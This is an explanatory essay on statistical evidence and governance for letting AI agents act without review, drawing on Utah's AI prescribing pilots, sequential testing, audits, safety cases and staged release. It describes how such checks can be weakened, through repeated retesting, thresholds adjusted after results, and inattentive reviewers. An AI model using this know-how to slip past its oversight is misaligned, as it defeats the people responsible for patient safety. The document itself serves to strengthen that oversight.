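In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Other accounts give different details. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which arranges temporary exemptions from state rules, lists approval of each prescription by two independent physicians in the first stage. In the last stage, it lists a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions and a full review of every reported adverse event. In the second stage, a physician reviews cases daily according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued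 Initial Prescriptions* (2026), but at least weekly according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Weekly review could leave a patient on the wrong treatment for days longer than daily review would.

Suppose each patient involves one independent decision and the physicians judge every decision correctly. By the rule of three, a record with no failures would then put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The table shows how likely systems of different quality are to produce such a record.

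| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 100 | Chance of no failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | below 0.001% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% |

A clean record at 100 would therefore be weak evidence that the system met a limit like 1.25%. At 500 it would be good evidence, but it wouldn't show whether one patient in 1,000 or one in 10,000 gets a harmful prescription. It also wouldn't cover kinds of patient who hadn't yet used the app, or side effects that appear after the review.

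Utah lets the system advance despite some disagreement with physicians, as long as it agrees with them at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", the rules that block or refer patients such as minors and pregnant women. ABC News also reports a requirement of no serious adverse events. If the operator calculated agreement from only 100 decisions, a system that truly disagreed with physicians on 8% of cases would still pass 18% of the time, and one that disagreed on 4% would fail 21% of the time. Nolla reports agreement of just over 96%, so its system could easily miss the target by chance. The state's requirement of "hundreds of cases" would make both errors less likely. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of failure, since two competent doctors may choose different creams.

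The last stage would be slow to detect a rare problem. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months for sampling. If the system wrote one bad prescription a month and nobody reported it, a 10% sample would have a 39% chance of missing all nine prescriptions.

The pilot's design is still reasonable for acne, mainly because the system can prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, not oral drugs such as isotretinoin, and can't treat severe cases. These restrictions limit the harm from each failure. A record of 500 good decisions shows only that failures are probably infrequent, so it would be weak support for letting an AI system prescribe heart medicine.

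Utah has also corrected a weakness in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the revised agreement requires 250 for each group of medications. If ten groups had shared the original 250 equally, a record with no failures would have put the upper bound for each group at 11%. With 250 each, it would be 1.2%.

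### Checking results repeatedly

An operator who collects results gradually will want to check them as they arrive, but each check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the operator would accept the illustrative agent after 239 tasks with no failures, 378 with one, about 500 with two, 620 with three or 730 with four. An agent that fails exactly 1.25% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each of these tests taken alone. But an operator who checks at all five points and stops at the first pass will accept it about 12% of the time.

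The remedy is to control the chance that the agent *ever* passes, which is how Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues define a valid evaluation. They allow the evaluator to leave a case unresolved, and they warn that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calculation of the error rate.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test meets this standard. After $n$ tasks with $f$ failures, the operator calculates how much better a failure rate of $p_1$ explains the results than a rate of $p_0$:

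$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-f}$$

For the illustrative agent, $p_0$ is the 1.25% limit and $p_1$ is the log-logistic's 0.91%. Each success raises $\Lambda$ by about 0.35%, and each failure cuts it by about 28%. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of wrongly allowing unattended use and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of wrongly refusing it, the operator stops when

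$$\Lambda \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{(allow)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Lambda \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \quad\text{(refuse)}$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$, the two boundaries are 16 and 0.21. Their logarithms give the counts in the written threshold. The agent passes after about 800 tasks if it has no failures, and each failure adds about 94 tasks to that requirement. Between the boundaries, the case is unresolved and full review continues.

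The operator can check after every task, and the chance of wrongly allowing an agent that is exactly at the limit remains about 5%. On average, the test takes about 3,600 tasks if the agent's true failure rate is 0.91% and about 1,100 if it is 1.48%, compared with 5,800 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. An unlucky run can take much longer.

This protection covers one test of one version. If the operator repeats the test after each refusal, an agent at the limit has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. The written threshold should therefore specify what must change before a refused agent can try again.

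### Evidence worth buying

For the illustrative decision, the most valuable evidence comes from testing many different one-minute tasks. With equal weights on the two curves, knowing for certain which was right would save about 93 units per 1,000 later tasks, because the operator could choose the cheaper option. A test of 230 tasks would save about 19 of those units, and a test of 2,300 would save about 70. If the operator runs the larger test on real work under review, it recovers its extra cost within about 1,500 further tasks. A separate benchmark of the same size would take about 33,000. Either is worthwhile for an agent that will do a million tasks a year.

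Repeated runs hardly improve the estimate of the average failure rate, but they help an operator decide what to do about the failures. An agent that fails 0.91% of the time will fail about 33 of 3,600 reviewed tasks. Rerunning each failed task ten times in a copy of the database would show whether to retry such tasks or send them to people.

However, reruns of failed tasks aren't a fair sample, so the operator shouldn't use them to study how the hazard changes during a task. Zhao calculated what happens when easier tasks are more likely to enter the analysis. In one example where the hazard was constant, this selection moved the estimate of $1/w$ from 1 to 1.73, which would wrongly indicate a falling hazard. An analyst estimating the hazard should choose beforehand which tasks to repeat.

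Near misses are errors that a safeguard or a reviewer caught before they did harm. They are more common than accidents, so they can reveal a dangerous pattern earlier. In the Doctronic pilot, reviewers analyse every disagreement between the AI and the clinician and score it for risk, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). An operator of the illustrative agent could record how much damage each corrected update would have done, to test the assumption that a failure causes a loss of 80 units.

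If people are unwilling to report near misses, the record will look better as safety gets worse. Utah treats a tool's referral of a case to a person as correct behaviour, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. Even with an honest record, no one can calculate the probability of a serious accident without knowing what share of near misses would have become one.

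An outside audit is most useful for finding errors that the operator's own scorers miss. If those scorers record a failure rate of 0.91%, undetected failures on another 0.34% of tasks would bring the agent to its limit. To rule this out with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to recheck nearly 900 apparently successful tasks and find no failures. This may cost as much as a small test, but more testing with the same scorers wouldn't reveal the failures they miss.

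Auditors can also look for situations the developer never tried. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* gives the state a working demonstration to attack and, for generative AI, a list of the test cases the applicant used in its own attacks. The list helps outsiders see what the applicant left out.

### Who proposes the models and who can object

A developer is usually best placed to propose the candidate models, because it has the data and understands the system. But it also benefits from a short, favourable list, so it should disclose every model it fitted, including those it rejected, and an outside assessor or regulator should be able to add others.

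Disputes are easier to settle if the burden of proof is clear beforehand. Someone who adds a model should show that it fits the existing results about as well as the others, or explain how the failures it predicts could happen. Otherwise, a critic could block any deployment by inventing a pessimistic enough curve. Once a model meets this standard, the developer should have to disprove it before the agent gets more autonomy. This may not take much testing. For example, 49 one-minute tasks without a failure would be enough to reject the 6% failure rate from the flat stretch. If no practical test can reject the model, as with very rare catastrophes, the developer should keep the lower autonomy level or limit the harm by other means.

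Utah's arrangements are close to this. Companies can propose their own benchmarks, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. The office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance" rather than just giving the company more time. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla requires all parties to sign any change to the plan, so Nolla can't relax its tests on its own.

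The agreement also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service. Liability affects the threshold because a company that bears only part of the harm will prefer a looser limit. If the illustrative operator bore 40 of the 80 units, its share of the harm would justify a failure rate of 2.5%, and the agent would appear acceptable under both the log-logistic and Weibull models. A regulator should derive the limit from the whole harm, regardless of who bears it.

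The Doctronic pilot shows what can happen when an expert body joins late. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. The board recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

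That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, since full review kept the risk to patients low while the state gathered data. But it didn't address the board's concern about what would happen once reviews became less frequent. The board was only advisory, so it couldn't stop the later phases. The board has since set up a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on new proposals. Involving the board before approval is better, because its objections can then change the tests as well as the decision to approve.

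A system may need approval from more than one regulator. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system needed federal review as a medical device. A written threshold should list the authority behind each permission and any approval still missing.

### Safety cases and review before wider use

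A failure rate below the limit isn't a complete argument for deployment. A safety case for unattended use of the illustrative agent would have to support four claims, each with its own evidence:

1. The agent fails on fewer than 1.25% of the updates.
2. An uncaught failure costs no more than 80 units on average, and backups limit the worst loss.
3. The updates it will do unattended resemble those that people reviewed.
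4. The 5% sample would reveal a serious deterioration before the losses became unacceptable.

Separating the claims shows which evidence a change would invalidate. If the operator let the agent email customers, all four claims would have to be revisited, since restoring a backup can't undo a sent email. If the operator only doubled the volume, the first claim would probably stand, but the fourth might not.

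Developers have begun to apply this approach to their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because the new abilities that emerge as models improve make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

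In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's staff, and release to the public. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Reviewing each move is sensible because evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. For example, OpenAI's staff may notice and report strange behaviour that a customer would overlook.

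A stage review is also a chance to withdraw permission, which requires a way to stop the system quickly. OpenAI has a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The illustrative operator could manage with a slower one, because its agent makes about 114 updates an hour (a million a year), and a one-hour delay at a 6% failure rate would cost about 550 units.

In its reviews, OpenAI is still judging its own product. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes how OpenAI brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. These should be settled in advance, because an assessor who finds a problem but can't publish it or challenge the company's response has little influence. The same terms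 would suit an assessor who wants to add a failure model to a developer's list.

### How the procedure goes wrong

The operator may adjust the threshold to fit the test result. Reducing the assumed harm from 80 units to 67 would raise the illustrative limit to 1.49%, and the agent would then pass under the Weibull model as well. A new harm estimate is a warning sign if it appears after the test and reverses the verdict. Not every late change is suspicious. Utah made Doctronic's criteria stricter during the pilot and published the change. Dated versions of the threshold, with a reason for each revision, let outsiders tell whether the operator changed it to fit the result.

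Analysts can also drop a model because it is inconvenient. They might say, perhaps correctly, that the flat stretch is peculiar to METR's tasks, and then leave out the model that includes it without testing that claim. Readers should be suspicious if the final list is shorter than the list of models the team fitted, or if every rejected model was more pessimistic than the ones the team kept. The document should list the rejected models with the evidence against each.

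After an update, an operator may go on relying on tests of a model it no longer uses. The signs are a version number that doesn't match the test report, or a failure count that combines several versions. If the new version fails 0.91% of the time, repeating the sequential test takes about 3,600 tasks, or about 32 hours of the illustrative agent's work. Full review during that period costs about 1,000 units more than unattended use. The agent saves about 275,000 units a year, so the operator could afford to retest it after every weekly update. But each new test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck, so a developer shouldn't be able to get one by making a trivial change.

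Inattentive reviewers are especially dangerous because they make the agent seem safer than it is. Suppose the Weibull model is right and the agent fails on 1.48% of updates, but tired reviewers notice only half of the failures. The recorded rate is then 0.74%, and the agent will probably pass the test for unattended use. Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to overlook the same failures. If each misses 20% of failures, both will miss the same 4% when their mistakes are independent, but up to 20% when their mistakes are correlated.

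Falling review times and long runs of approvals may be signs that reviewers are checking less carefully, though a good agent would also produce long runs of approvals. A better check is to insert known errors among the updates without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers catch all of 59 inserted errors, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of errors of that kind. The inserted errors have to be as hard to spot as the agent's real ones, and someone has to remove any the reviewers miss before those errors reach the customer database.
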